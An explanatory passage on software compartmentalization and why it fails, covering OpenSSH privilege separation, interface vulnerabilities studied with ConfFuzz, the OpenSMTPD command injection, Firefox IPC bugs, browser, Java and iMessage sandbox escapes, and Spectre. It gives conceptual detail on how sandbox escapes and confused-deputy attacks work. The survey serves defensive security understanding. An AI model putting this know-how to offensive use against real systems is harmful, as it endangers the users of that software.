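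The new clean-up call led to the second flaw. In OpenSSH's own version, the function did nothing dangerous in practice, so Qualys considered the call safe. Red Hat, a Linux distributor, had added audit-logging code to the same function, and that code was not safe to run from a signal handler. OpenSSH's developers removed the call after about nine months for other reasons, but Red Hat's product was based on a version that still had it. Neither organisation could have seen the flaw by looking only at its own changes.

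The public records of these flaws were poor at first. In *CVE-2024-6387*, Miller (2024) complained that the entry for the second flaw did not make clear that it affected only Red Hat's versions and users of the same patch. The entry for the first flaw listed only Red Hat's systems as affected and did not mention that a stranger could run code on the server. Solar Designer replied that somebody had since corrected part of this, but that the entry still did not mention code execution. Such errors are also a problem for the retrospective studies by Barth and colleagues and Biggs and colleagues, which classified flaws from the same public catalogue.

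### What attackers exploited in 2025

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), a review by Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public) in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them (at most eight), a historical low and well down from 2021 and 2022, when browsers made up much of the total. Operating system zero-days rose to 39 in 2025, from 33 in 2023 and 31 in 2024.

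Charrier and colleagues take the fall as a sign that efforts to harden browsers are working. They add that attackers have become better at hiding, which may have reduced the number of browser attacks observed. This would explain the browsers' falling share only if attackers improved more at hiding browser attacks than other kinds, since an equal improvement would leave the share unchanged. The count cannot rule out that possibility.

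The browser's share of flaws can also fall without any drop in the number of attacks. If an attack once needed a single browser flaw, and because of the sandbox now needs two operating-system flaws as well, the browser's share of the flaws in that attack falls from 100% to 33%. Charrier and colleagues report that several exploit chains in 2025 used three or more flaws, which raised the count for mobile devices. The small number of browser zero-days is therefore better evidence than the percentage. Sandboxes may also have caused part of the rise in operating-system flaws, since the browser sandbox escapes that Google analysed that year all went through the operating system or the hardware.

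Attackers also had easier targets. Products for businesses accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, the highest number and share that Google has recorded. About half of those were in security and networking equipment, where missing input checks and incomplete permission checks were common. An organisation with a well-separated browser can still lose its data through such a device. The figures are consistent with separation making browsers harder to attack, but they don't separate its effect from that of other browser improvements, or show that people who use browsers suffered fewer successful attacks overall.

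### Bernstein's objection

Containing flaws may be the wrong aim. In a 2007 retrospective on ten years of qmail, Bernstein called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He wrote that limiting a program's powers might reduce the damage from some security holes but almost never fixes them, and that it distracts from work that would fix them.

His example was the helper program that looked up website addresses for the Netscape browser. Researchers had confined it so that it could not read the user's disk. A bug later found in the lookup code let an attacker take over the helper, give Netscape false addresses for any website, and so steal the user's web connections. Bugs in the helper could still harm the user and still needed fixing, just as they had before the confinement.

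Bernstein wanted programmers to reduce the amount of trusted code instead, meaning all code that can violate the user's security requirements. He thought people badly underestimated how much there was. Students in a course he taught in 2004 found 44 security holes, most of them in programs that people wrongly regard as irrelevant to security, such as a library for playing films. Code stops being trusted in this sense once programmers confine it as tightly as Bernstein's image converter, so that an attacker who takes it over gains nothing. He thought programmers could also confine the part of Sendmail that extracts an address from an email this way. Dowd had found a hole there in 2003 that gave attackers superuser powers.

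This standard is much stricter than those of the three retrospective studies. Applying it to their flaws gives very different totals:

| Study | Flaws considered | Damage limited | Harmless by Bernstein's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provos and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Barth and colleagues (most serious flaws only) | 54 | 38 | 0 |
| Biggs and colleagues | 112 | 107 | 45 |

Two of the five OpenSSH flaws count as harmless because they required a login, so the attacker gains no new powers. The other three still let a stranger open network connections from the machine. None of the 38 browser flaws counts as harmless, since an attacker in control of a renderer could read every stored password. The 45 Linux flaws counted as harmless have no effect on the imagined application, though some might harm other programs. That number rises to 64 if one ignores attacks that only stop a service, as Bernstein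 did in his guarantee for qmail.

Adrian Colyer, reviewing Bernstein's paper on his blog in 2018, accepted the overall argument but doubted that least privilege brings no progress at all. Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota present the Netscape example more narrowly, as a case of "ineffective privilege separation", which implies that a better division could have been effective. Qmail's record does not settle whether least privilege helps. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, objects that Bernstein compared qmail only with Sendmail and ignored Postfix and other rivals. Postfix relies heavily on limiting privileges, so its record would have been a more useful comparison.

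CVE-2024-6387 supports Bernstein's argument. OpenSSH had used privilege separation by default for two decades, but separation did nothing to limit this flaw because it was in the privileged process. The simplest repair Qualys offered was to delete the logging code from the handler, the kind of reduction in trusted code that Bernstein recommended. Charrier and colleagues also report that some attackers now need fewer flaws, or only one, because they seek less access, inside a single application. These attackers need only what the application's compartment already contains.

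The double free of 2023 counts against Bernstein's test, which asks only whether a bug can do harm. The bug needed fixing wherever it was, as Bernstein would have said. But users were exposed to it from the release of version 9.1 until they installed the repair, and during that time it mattered a great deal whether a successful attacker got the whole machine or one nearly powerless process. The safeguard deleted in 2020 was missing for more than three years before anyone noticed the danger. Programmers cannot fix holes they do not know about, so limiting the damage in the meantime has a value that the test leaves out.

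In practice the two approaches use many of the same mechanisms. Bernstein's tools for confining the image converter included an empty directory and an account that nothing else uses, as with OpenSSH's first child. But he drew the boundaries differently. The people who confined Netscape's helper restricted it to the files and devices it needed, whereas Bernstein wanted to keep data from different sources apart. He complained in 2007 that nothing stopped one web page from stealing another page's data inside the same browser. Chromium's original design didn't solve that problem a year later, but Chromium later limited each renderer to one website's data, which is the kind of division he wanted.

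## The interface between the parts: how privileged code is misled

An attacker who takes over one compartment of a program may not need to break out of it, because the compartment still sends requests and data to the privileged part and the attacker now controls what it sends. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "compartment interface vulnerabilities" for flaws that let such messages mislead the receiver, and describes them as a form of the confused deputy problem.

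### How an ordinary function call becomes an attack route

Programs consist largely of functions that call one another. A function that copies text, for example, might receive the text's memory address and length from its caller, and it often checks neither. This is reasonable in an undivided program, because the function and its caller share the same memory. An attacker who controlled the caller could already change anything in that memory, and would gain nothing by passing a false address.

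Suppose programmers now put the caller in a sandbox. An attacker who takes over the caller can no longer reach the rest of the program's memory directly, but the function outside still accepts addresses from the caller and acts on them, so the attacker has a reason to send a false one. The function's code has not changed and may have worked well for 20 years, but it now has to defend a boundary, which its author never designed it to do.

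Lefeuvre and colleagues give an example from ImageMagick, a program that converts images. It relies on a library called libghostscript, which has a long record of serious vulnerabilities and is therefore an obvious candidate for a sandbox. A research tool called Cali can build the sandbox automatically. It runs the library in a separate process and puts the data that both sides need in shared memory. When the library has a message for ImageMagick, the following happens:

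1. The library calls a function that belongs to ImageMagick, and supplies a destination, the address of the message and the message's length.
2. Cali transfers the call to ImageMagick's process, where the function has access to all of ImageMagick's memory.
3. The function copies the stated number of bytes from the message to the destination, without properly checking any of the three values.

Normally this just stores a message. But an attacker who controls the library also controls the three values, and can use them to make ImageMagick write any data anywhere in its own memory, as often as they like. The isolation between the two processes doesn't prevent this, because ImageMagick does the writing and the library never touches that memory itself.

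### Leaks, corrupted data and bad timing

Lefeuvre and colleagues sort interface flaws into three classes with eight subclasses. They also wrote a testing tool, which could look for only some of them:

| Class | What the part under attack does wrong | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Reveals addresses in its own memory | No |
| Leaked data | Reveals secrets, such as keys | No |
| Corrupted data | Follows a false address | Yes |
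| Corrupted data | Uses a false size or position | Yes |
| Corrupted data | Uses an object with false contents | Yes |
| Order or timing | Accepts calls in an order it was not written for | Partly |
| Order or timing | Relies on a lock that the other side has tampered with | Partly |
| Order or timing | Checks shared data that the other side then changes | No |

Leaks are often accidental. A program may hand over a whole record when the other side needs one field, or reuse a block of memory that still contains old data. Even a leaked address is useful to an attacker, because operating systems place data at random addresses to make attacks harder. Programmers can try to mark secret data and track where it goes, but they make mistakes. Lefeuvre and colleagues mention that an earlier attempt to isolate the secrets in OpenSSL, the cryptography library, failed because its developers misjudged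 which data were private.

The ImageMagick flaw belongs to the corrupted-data class, as does a 2026 Firefox flaw (CVE-2026-2778) that Mozilla describes in a bug report. A message to the browser included the number of items it contained, and the receiving code used that number without counting the items. If the number was 100 but the message held only one item, the code read far past the end of the list. Sizes are fairly easy to check once somebody thinks of it, but false contents are harder to catch because whether a value is acceptable depends on what the program will do with it, and no general tool has that information.

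Timing flaws depend on when something happens. A compartment may offer one function that prepares a task and another that carries it out, and fail if a caller uses the second without the first. A lock is a marker in memory that stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, so a part that can alter the marker can disrupt any code that relies on the lock. An attacker can also put harmless data in shared memory, wait for the other side to check it, and replace it before the other side uses it.

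### Testing 39 ways to split a program

To find out how common interface flaws are, Lefeuvre and colleagues built ConfFuzz, a fuzzer, which is a tool that feeds altered data to software to try to crash it. Most fuzzers alter the input a program receives from outside, such as a file. ConfFuzz works inside the running program, at a place where someone might want to split it. It lists the functions and data types that would cross the split, runs the program on a normal workload, and alters some of the values that one side passes to the other. When the other side crashes with a memory error, ConfFuzz discards duplicates, reproduces the crash, and looks for the smallest set of alterations that causes it. It then varies the altered values to check whether an attacker could choose which address the program reads or writes.

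The researchers tested 39 ways to split software, combining 25 popular applications with 36 possible interfaces. In 31 of these splits, the attacker controlled a library or plug-in module that a sandbox would confine. In the other eight, the attacker controlled the rest of the program and tried to reach into a safebox. Earlier research had proposed 16 of the 39 splits.

ConfFuzz produced 15,371 crashes, which were traced to 629 distinct flaws, 379 in the sandbox scenarios and 250 in the safebox ones. Only three scenarios had no flaws. More than three quarters of the scenarios had at least one flaw that made the part under attack write to memory improperly, and the attacker could choose the address in about two thirds of the write flaws.

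The safeboxes did worse, averaging 31 flaws per scenario against 12 for the sandboxes. One interface in the encryption program GPG accounts for 105 of the 250 safebox flaws, but the other seven safeboxes still average about 21. All eight had a flaw that let the attacker read memory at a chosen address, which a safebox is supposed to prevent. For OpenSSL, the researchers extracted a secret key at both places where earlier projects had drawn the boundary. Eight scenarios are a small sample, but the result agrees with the earlier point that success with sandboxes is weak evidence that safeboxes will work.

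The 629 flaws are only potential vulnerabilities. Nearly all the boundaries were hypothetical, and anyone who actually split these programs would presumably fix some of the flaws. The count may also miss flaws, because ConfFuzz did not test for leaks and usually exercised only part of an interface (24 of 379 functions in one library). The total is therefore a better guide to the work of splitting an existing program than to the security of split programs already in use.

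Two of the flaws did affect software as people ran it. One was in the web server Nginx, which has a privileged master process and less privileged workers. A captured worker could corrupt the master's memory by tampering with a lock that the master releases when a worker crashes. The flaw was about ten years old, but it would have done little damage because the master would overwrite only bytes that matched the worker's process number. The other was in sudo, a program that runs commands with superuser powers. ConfFuzz found an error of similar age in sudo's password check, which a user could trigger with a short password even with no compartments involved (CVE-2022-43995).

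### Why one function can be worse than 47

A natural way to judge an interface is to count its functions, on the assumption that fewer are safer. In this study the count was no guide:

| Program and interface | Functions exercised | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Apache web server and its Markdown module | 1 | 71 |
| Apache web server and the Markdown library | 4 | 13 |
| ImageMagick and its TIFF library | 13 | 14 |
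| GPG and its cryptography library | 15 | 105 |
| ImageMagick and its PNG library | 17 | 44 |
| Tests of libxml2's writing functions | 47 | 0 |

Across the 39 scenarios, the correlation between an interface's size and its number of flaws was between −0.1 and 0.1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few scenarios, a true correlation of about 0.3 would be hard to rule out, so size may matter a little, but it clearly matters less than the kind of data that crosses the interface.

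The two Apache rows show why. Markdown is a simple notation for formatting text, and the module uses the library to convert it into web pages, so isolating either one would give much the same protection. The library is independent of Apache's internal workings, but the module receives Apache's complete record of the current request. Over 60% of the record's more than 75 fields are addresses, many of which lead to further records about the connection, the server and its memory. Most modules need only a few of the fields, but Apache's designers gave them all of it to make modules fast and flexible. Modules were the isolated part in five of the 31 sandbox scenarios and accounted for 166 of the 379 flaws. Apache's modular design made the boundary harder to defend, although modular design is often thought to make a program easier to split.

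In the three scenarios without flaws, data went only one way. The Unix program su, for example, sends log messages to an auditing library and uses nothing that comes back, so a compromised library cannot mislead it.

Few interfaces can be that simple, and adding checks to the others often isn't enough. The download program curl takes data from a library that handles web traffic and passes it to a library that encrypts it. Curl's code doesn't include the encryption library's rules for valid data, and the encryption library is written to trust curl. ConfFuzz could therefore crash the encryption library from the web-traffic library, although the two never communicate directly.

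The caller of OpenSSL's encryption function specifies where in memory the key, the input and the output are. The function has no record of which keys exist, so it cannot check these locations. Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that a safe version would have to keep a record of its own keys and reject input or output areas that overlap them, which means redesigning the interface. Firefox's developers had a similar difficulty in 2026 with CVE-2026-4722. The browser should have checked whether a process that sent a reference to a page was supposed to have one. But the code that unpacked the reference had no information about which process had sent it, and the developer nika expected that a fix would have to add this information first.

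### Two user names in OpenSSH's monitor

Interface flaws also occur in programs whose designers expected an attacker to take over one part. OpenSSH's monitor permits only certain requests at each stage of a login. In 2015 Moritz Jodeit of Blue Frost Security found two gaps in the monitor's rules for PAM, a system that lets administrators plug in different ways of checking a user's identity.

The more serious gap concerned the user name. According to Blue Frost Security's *OpenSSH PAM Privilege Separation Vulnerabilities* (2015), the monitor looked up the user's account early in the login. When the PAM stage began, the child process sent the name again, and the monitor stored the new name but kept the old account. The names always matched when the child was working properly, but if they differed, the monitor would check one user's password and then log in the other. An attacker who had captured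 the child and had any valid account on the machine could therefore become any user, including the superuser. The monitor's rules on the order of requests did not prevent this, because every request came at its proper stage.

The other gap was in the order of requests that the monitor allowed. The child could tell the monitor to discard its record of the PAM login and then send requests that relied on that record. The rules permitted only one discard request, but they did not block the other requests afterwards. Blue Frost Security found no useful attack, because only the discard request could complete a PAM login, and the child had already used it.

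Jodeit (2015), in a mailing-list reply, traced both gaps to code that the developers had merged in 2003, a year after privilege separation became the default. The developers fixed them in version 7.0, and OpenSSH (2015) confirmed that an attacker would first have had to take over the child. But Jodeit also noticed that a child under an attacker's control could send the PAM requests even if the administrator had turned off the login methods that used them. Miller (2016) tightened the monitor a year later, after Solar Designer reminded him of the discussion. From version 7.4, OpenSSH enforced the order of login requests more strictly and accepted them only for methods that the administrator had enabled.

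Version 7.4 also fixed a flaw that let the child reach the shared-memory manager even when compression was switched off. In both cases, a well-behaved child would not request a feature that was turned off, but the monitor would still accept the request.

Another form of the confusion over names appeared in OpenSSH 10.2, where a bug could leave PAM and the rest of the server with different usernames for the same login. OpenSSH (2026) fixed it in April 2026.

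### A mail server that ran an attacker's commands

In 2020, attackers could exploit OpenSMTPD, the mail server of the operating system OpenBSD, without first capturing one of its compartments. OpenSMTPD handles network connections in an unprivileged process that sees only an empty directory and can make few system calls. A privileged process starts a delivery program for each incoming message. The network process checks every address and is supposed to reject characters that could cause trouble later.

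*OpenSMTPD advisory dissected* (Chehade, 2020), a post by one of the server's developers, explains how the arrangement failed. In 2014 Chehade changed the check to accept addresses without a domain, the part after the @ sign, because some mail programs send them. By mistake, the new code also accepted such addresses when they contained forbidden characters. This did no harm at first, because no later step treated those characters as special.

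In 2018 OpenSMTPD's developers moved delivery into separate programs, partly to simplify the privileged process. The server now built a command line that could include the sender's address and passed it to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. An address with certain characters could therefore contain a command that the shell would run. For most delivery methods the damage would have been limited, because the delivery program runs with the recipient's powers and OpenSMTPD refuses to run it as superuser. But the default was mbox, an old format that keeps everyone's mailboxes in a shared directory where ordinary users cannot create files, so its delivery program had to start with superuser powers.

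Qualys' *LPE and RCE in OpenSMTPD (CVE-2020-7247)* (2020) reported that an attacker could run commands as superuser on OpenBSD and on a version of Linux. With the default settings, the attacker needed existing access to the machine, but if an administrator had set OpenSMTPD to accept outside mail, an attacker could do this remotely.

Chehade described the bug as "a correct implementation of an incorrect logic". No memory was corrupted and no process misbehaved, so the protections against misbehaving code did not trigger. The address passed from one process to the next in the normal way. When Qualys told him it had found something, Chehade spent hours searching the privileged code and found no bug, because the mistake was in the unprivileged process. A bug there should have been harmless, by the reasoning behind OpenSSH's line count.

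Part of the trouble was that OpenSMTPD's privileged side relied on a check made by the unprivileged side. Chromium's developers avoid this by not relying for security on checks that a renderer makes on its own requests. Obenour, a mail-server user, pointed out in a message to Postfix's author that Postfix does not use a shell for delivery by default. When it does, its delivery service replaces the dangerous characters itself, whatever the network-facing part has let through. Obenour was not sure that OpenSMTPD would withstand a captured network process even after the repairs, a reasonable doubt because such a process could skip the address check.

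Four weeks after the first flaw, Qualys' *LPE and RCE in OpenSMTPD's default install (CVE-2020-8794)* (2020) disclosed another, which also let an attacker run commands as superuser. Chehade had already argued that fixing the address check was not enough, because further checks might contain the same mistake. He wanted to remove the privileges that made such a mistake dangerous. He proposed that OpenSMTPD stop delivering mail to the superuser, and that it create and lock the mailbox itself, so that the delivery program could start without privileges.

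### Narrower messages

The most direct defence is to share less across the boundary. Lefeuvre and colleagues advise designers to pass only simple objects that the receiver can check, and to give each side its own memory and open files. They say that if a compartment cannot avoid sharing complicated records, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

Parts of Firefox are written in JavaScript, and the processes that display web pages can send JavaScript values to the privileged parent process. According to the Mozilla developer mccr8, in *[meta] Type checking for JS IPC messages*, a sender can use any value, but the receiving code usually isn't written with hostile messages in mind. Two related attacks at the hacking contest Pwn2Own exploited this. Most of the messages are simple, so Firefox's developers plan to make programmers declare what kind of value they expect and have the browser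 reject anything else.

As a step towards this, *New serializer for child-to-parent JS actor messages* (McCreight, 2025) announced new code for packing these messages. The code contained a serious bug of its own. Mozilla's engineers had found hundreds of bugs with the help of AI models, and this was one of twelve that they described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026).

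The bug concerned the computer's format for decimal numbers, in which many different bit patterns mean "not a number", the result of a calculation such as zero divided by zero. Firefox's JavaScript engine needs only one of these patterns and uses some of the others to mark things that are not numbers, such as references to objects in memory. *NaN-boxing type confusion in JSIPCValue deserialization*, by the engineer decoder, reported that the new code stored incoming numbers exactly as they arrived. A captured process could therefore send a "number" that the parent process would treat as a reference to an object at an address the attacker chose. The engine already had a function to replace all such patterns with the standard one. The new code was meant to make messages safer, but it reintroduced a problem that the older message code handled correctly. Mozilla's programmers had discussed the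 same danger in the older format about 15 years earlier.

In another of the twelve bugs, a captured process could send an image for use as wallpaper, and the parent process would decode it. Image decoders are complicated, and an attacker could use a flaw in this one to escape the sandbox. The decoding was happening in the wrong process, whether or not anyone had found such a flaw. In related work on website icons, Mozilla's developers planned to decode untrusted images in a sandboxed process and return only a plain picture. The first draft returned it as a PNG, which the parent process would still have to decode, so the developer wanted to use a simpler format.

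A message can also fit a strict format and still be false. The second user name in OpenSSH, for example, was correctly formatted. Strict formats are harder to use when messages have to be free text or program code, as they often do between AI models.

### Copying before checking

To prevent the other side from changing data after a check, the receiver can copy the data into private memory, check the copy, and use only that. Ordinary requests to OpenSSH's monitor have this protection because they arrive through a connection between the processes, not in shared memory. Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend copying every object that crosses a boundary and checking it before doing anything else, even looking at an error code. About 42% of the crashes in their study needed more than one alteration, and many of those in the sandbox scenarios started with a false error code that sent the program into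 poorly protected code.

A receiver that copies data still has to work out what to check. An exact copy of a false address is still false, and a record full of addresses is hard to copy safely because the receiver has to decide which of them to follow. The copying code can also be wrong. Mozilla's *Crash in nsExpatDriver::WillBuildModel* records a case in Firefox where the code reserved twice the space it needed but copied only half the data, and each error had kept the other from being noticed.

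### Types that force a check

Programmers also forget to check. RLBox, a tool that Firefox uses to confine libraries written by others, makes forgetting harder by marking every value that comes out of a library as untrusted. A program that uses such a value without checking it will not compile. RLBox makes some checks itself, such as whether an address from the library points inside the library's own memory. It also copies data before the programmer's check runs.

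Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* lists six confined libraries, including a spelling checker and a reader for compressed fonts. Firefox's build tools first translate each library into WebAssembly, a restricted form of code that can use only its own area of memory, and then back into ordinary code. The library therefore stays in the same process as the code that calls it. Some builds of Firefox turn this confinement off, and it is unavailable on certain processors. In those cases, RLBox passes everything directly to the unconfined library.

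Lefeuvre and colleagues consider RLBox the most comprehensive protection for interfaces, but point out that it can only make a programmer write a check and can't ensure that the check is correct. For text, it verifies that the string ends properly but not that the contents are safe to use. It also depends on C++ features that C lacks, and adapting a program to it takes considerable manual work. No tool they examined covers all eight subclasses, and they expect combining enough tools to come close would make programs impractically slow, though they did not measure this.

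One of the twelve bugs that Mozilla's engineers described in May 2026 was in RLBox itself. According to their one-line description, an attacker who controlled a confined library could escape through a gap in the logic that verifies values as they are copied out. Programmers who had written every check that RLBox required could still have been exposed, because they also relied on RLBox's own code to be correct.

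## The layer that enforces the separation: sandbox escapes through systems and hardware

An attacker who has captured a compartment can attack the privileged part that answers its requests, and also the operating system and processor that confine it. If the compartment can reach a flaw in the operating system or processor, the attacker may escape without sending the privileged part any message.

### What holds compartments apart

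Most split programs rely on processes to keep their parts separate. For each process, the kernel maintains a page table of the memory that the process may read, write or run code from. The processor checks every access against this table and blocks any that is not permitted. To use a file or the network, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Designers can add a filter that makes the kernel reject all but a short list of calls. A captured process can then reach less of the kernel's code, but the calls it can still make run with the kernel's full privileges.

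Other mechanisms draw the boundary elsewhere, and each depends on further code or hardware:

| Mechanism | How it confines code | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and page tables | The processor checks each memory access against the kernel's table | Kernel, firmware, processor |
| System-call filter | The kernel rejects calls that are not on a list | The list, and the kernel code behind every permitted call |
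| Virtual machine | A program called a hypervisor maintains a further set of tables, which confines a whole operating system | Hypervisor, firmware, processor |
| Language runtime | The language gives code no means of referring to memory it should not touch | Compiler or checker, runtime, trusted libraries |
| Protection keys | Each block of memory has a number, and running code needs the matching key | Processor, kernel, and software that guards the keys |

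Lefeuvre and colleagues point out that engineers designed many such mechanisms for other purposes. Protection keys, for example, are fast because a program can change its own keys without calling the kernel. An attacker who controls the program could change them too, unless additional software prevents it.

The kernel is usually the largest component a designer has to trust. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (Lim, Eyers and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 1,000 vulnerabilities discovered in Linux in five years. Even a flaw in a Wi-Fi driver can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The mathematical proof of the seL4 kernel's 9,000 lines of code took 11 person-years. At the same rate, a proof of the roughly 24 million lines in one version of Linux would take about 29,000 person-years, and Linux's programmers make more than 75,000 changes a year.

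Smaller enforcing layers have flaws too. Linux can run short programs from users inside the kernel once a checker has established that they are safe. Lim and colleagues note that this checker has had many vulnerabilities.

### The browser escapes of 2025

Charrier and colleagues reviewed five escapes from browser sandboxes that came to light in 2025:

| Flaw | Component involved | Other flaws in the same attack |
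|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-2783 | Windows | A renderer flaw that nobody recovered |
| CVE-2025-48543 | Android's runtime for apps | A renderer flaw |
| CVE-2025-27038 | Qualcomm's graphics library | A renderer flaw and a graphics driver flaw |
| CVE-2025-6558 | The graphics library for Mali chips | A renderer flaw and a Linux kernel flaw |
| CVE-2025-14174 | Apple's graphics system | Not described |

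The Windows flaw concerned handles, the numbers a process uses to refer to things that Windows has let it use. Chrome's browser process passes handles between compartments that lack the permissions to do so themselves. Kaspersky, the security company that discovered the attack, explains in *Mem3nt0 mori* that a few special values mean "the current process" or "the current thread" (a thread is one sequence of instructions within a program), so what they refer to depends on which process uses them. Chrome's code checked for the current-process value but not the current-thread value, so a captured renderer could send the latter and get back a handle to a thread in the browser process.

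Kaspersky found the flaw in March 2025, when attackers were sending fake conference invitations to Russian media outlets, universities and government organisations. Clicking the link in the invitation was enough to infect a computer. The attack puzzled the analysts at first because it escaped the sandbox without doing anything obviously malicious or forbidden. Firefox's developers soon found a similar flaw in their own browser.

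On Android, attackers could target a privileged system service without misleading the browser process. The service rebuilds objects from messages that other processes send it, and Android lets a renderer get such a message to it. When a message described a kind of object that should never exist on its own, rebuilding that object corrupted the service's memory, and the attacker could then run code with system-level powers. Charrier and colleagues had already seen attackers use the same route with older flaws, so repairing this one did not close the route.

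The graphics flaws came from a feature browsers can't easily do without. Web pages may send drawing commands to a device's graphics chip, and a library written for that chip turns the commands into instructions. In both Android cases, an unusual sequence of commands corrupted the library's memory. Chrome runs the Qualcomm library in a separate graphics process, so an attacker who exploited the library still needed a flaw in the driver.

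Apple has tried to reduce this kind of exposure. Beer (2023) reports that the company removed the Safari renderer's direct access to graphics hardware. Another process must still pass the renderer's drawing commands to the chip, and that process has to be able to withstand a hostile renderer.

### What Google meant by "not generic"

Charrier and colleagues found that all five escapes in 2025 depended on a particular operating system or piece of hardware. They list three earlier flaws, from 2021 and 2023, that were instead generic to the browser sandbox.

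The browser's own code was also partly at fault. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025), the official record of the Windows flaw, places it in Chrome's messaging code, and Google fixed it there. Windows had behaved as documented. Kaspersky called the flaw a logic error where Chrome and Windows meet, which seems the fairest description. Two of the graphics flaws also involved Google's ANGLE, a layer that translates drawing commands for each device. ANGLE passed an invalid sequence of commands to the Mali library and gave Apple's graphics system the wrong size for a block of memory.

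In three of the five cases, the browser's developers could have prevented the escape with better checks. But they would have needed detailed knowledge of other people's software, including a decades-old Windows shortcut.

The finding is still partly good news for the sandbox. An escape through Qualcomm's library doesn't work on a Windows computer, so attackers who want to reach everyone need several escapes. But five cases are too few to establish a trend, and they include only attacks that somebody noticed.

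### Java's trusted library

Java's designers put the boundary in the language runtime. Web pages could include small Java programs called applets, which had few permissions but ran in the same process as Java's own fully privileged library code.

When a program tried to open a file, the runtime checked the chain of function calls that had led to the request. It refused if any function in the chain lacked permission, unless a library function had explicitly authorized the request. However, some library functions checked only their immediate caller, so an applet could pass the check by getting another, trusted library function to make the call. This was another confused deputy problem, this time in the layer that enforced the separation.

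*An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016) collected 87 public exploits, of which 61 were distinct and worked. Of these 61, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two only stopped the system from working. Twenty-two involved confused deputies.

The 56 complete bypasses do not give a failure rate, because the researchers kept only attacks that worked. One security company had also published 52 of the original 87, so the collection partly reflects what that company looked for. But according to a press release from Fraunhofer IEM, one of the institutes behind the study, Java was cybercriminals' main way into computers in 2013 and 2014.

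Java's sandbox needed more than a dozen security mechanisms to all work together, and a flaw almost anywhere in Java's library could also defeat it. One exploit used a class that was meant for managing running programs but let any caller load any part of the library. Java's developers barred applets from the most dangerous packages, but the number of barred packages grew from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a later release of Java 8. About half the exploits used something from the barred packages directly.

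The study also suggests that implicit grants of privilege are riskier than explicit ones. Only four exploits abused library code that explicitly raised its caller's privileges, while more than 20 abused functions that did so implicitly, by trusting their immediate caller. Holzinger and colleagues think explicit grants are easier to control, although they want more research on this. They also found that fixes often closed one hole without removing its cause, so attackers could replace the blocked step of an exploit with a similar one.

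### Code outside Apple's BlastDoor

Apple's BlastDoor, introduced in 2020 to interpret nearly all the data in incoming iMessages, is a much stricter sandbox than Java's. Apple aimed to make it "as close to compute-only as possible", according to a comment in its configuration file that Groß (2021) found by reverse-engineering the system. BlastDoor could not contact hardware drivers or open outgoing network connections, and it could use almost no files. These limits come close to Bernstein's standard that an attacker who takes over the confined code should gain nothing. BlastDoor also had a system-call filter, but Apple was not yet enforcing it.

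In 2021 the research group Citizen Lab captured FORCEDENTRY, an attack that had been used against a Saudi activist. It came from NSO Group, which sells hacking tools to governments, and the victim did not have to click anything. Beer and Groß (2021) traced it to Apple's feature for making animated GIFs loop endlessly. A process outside BlastDoor prepared each GIF before the message appeared.

The code was probably meant only to copy the file and change one setting, but it decoded the whole image. It used a library that ignores a file's name and works out the format from its contents, so the attackers were able to send a PDF labelled as a GIF. Anyone who could send a message could reach more than 20 image decoders outside BlastDoor, probably totalling hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

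The process that decoded it had a weaker sandbox. Beer and Groß (2022) found that the attackers escaped this sandbox through a telephone service that the process was allowed to contact. The service accepted almost any kind of object in one part of a message, and a series of ordinary library features then made it run instructions contained in that object. The attack did not corrupt the service's memory, so protections against memory errors had no effect. Beer and Groß were most struck by how much code an attacker could reach from a sandbox that should have been fairly tight. Apple later moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor.

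Charrier and colleagues describe a similar gap on Samsung phones, where a service decoded images without sandboxing the decoder. A single flaw gave attackers every photo and video on the phone, so they did not need an exploit chain.

NSO Group's BLASTPASS attack of 2023 hid an image in a file for Apple's Wallet app. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) found that in the samples Beer studied, the phone decoded the image inside the BlastDoor sandbox, although other researchers had assumed that this again happened outside it. The attackers therefore probably needed a separate sandbox escape. Beer thinks an encrypted later stage contained one, but he could not recover it. Crash records from later attacks suggest that attackers could also reach the same decoder outside BlastDoor.

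The sandbox had also become looser in one respect. Groß had found that BlastDoor could not contact any hardware drivers, but the rules Beer published four years later let it use several graphics drivers. Beer concludes that separating processes makes exploit chains longer without necessarily reducing the amount of code that strangers can reach.

### Leaks through the processor

All these escapes depend on mistakes in software. Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack disclosed in 2018, exploit the way processors save time.

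A processor may have to wait hundreds of cycles for a value from memory. Many processors use the time to guess what the program will do next and work ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it loaded into the cache, a small, fast store of recently used memory, stays there. A program can detect this by timing its own memory accesses.

Suppose a secret is a digit from 0 to 9, and the discarded work loads one of ten blocks of memory depending on the digit. Whichever block is now quickest to read reveals the digit, even though neither program has sent the other a message.

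In a Spectre attack, the attacker induces another program to do the discarded work. That program reads only memory it has permission to read, so the page table does not block it. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Spectre Attacks* to read the entire memory of a test program. They also wrote a web page script that read data from the browser process running it. They confirmed that the attacks worked on Intel and AMD processors, and on Samsung and Qualcomm processors found in popular phones.

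Meltdown lets an attacker's program briefly break the page table's rule against reading kernel memory. The affected Intel processors block the read, but only after later instructions have used the data and left traces in the cache. Kocher and colleagues note that the fix for Meltdown does not protect against Spectre.

According to Lefeuvre and colleagues, attacks of this general type have defeated page tables, protection keys and WebAssembly, which Firefox uses to confine libraries. The countermeasures slow programs considerably, and no single layer can provide all of them. Browser developers can also limit what a script can steal, even if it can read everything in its own process, by keeping other websites' data in other processes, as Chromium now does.

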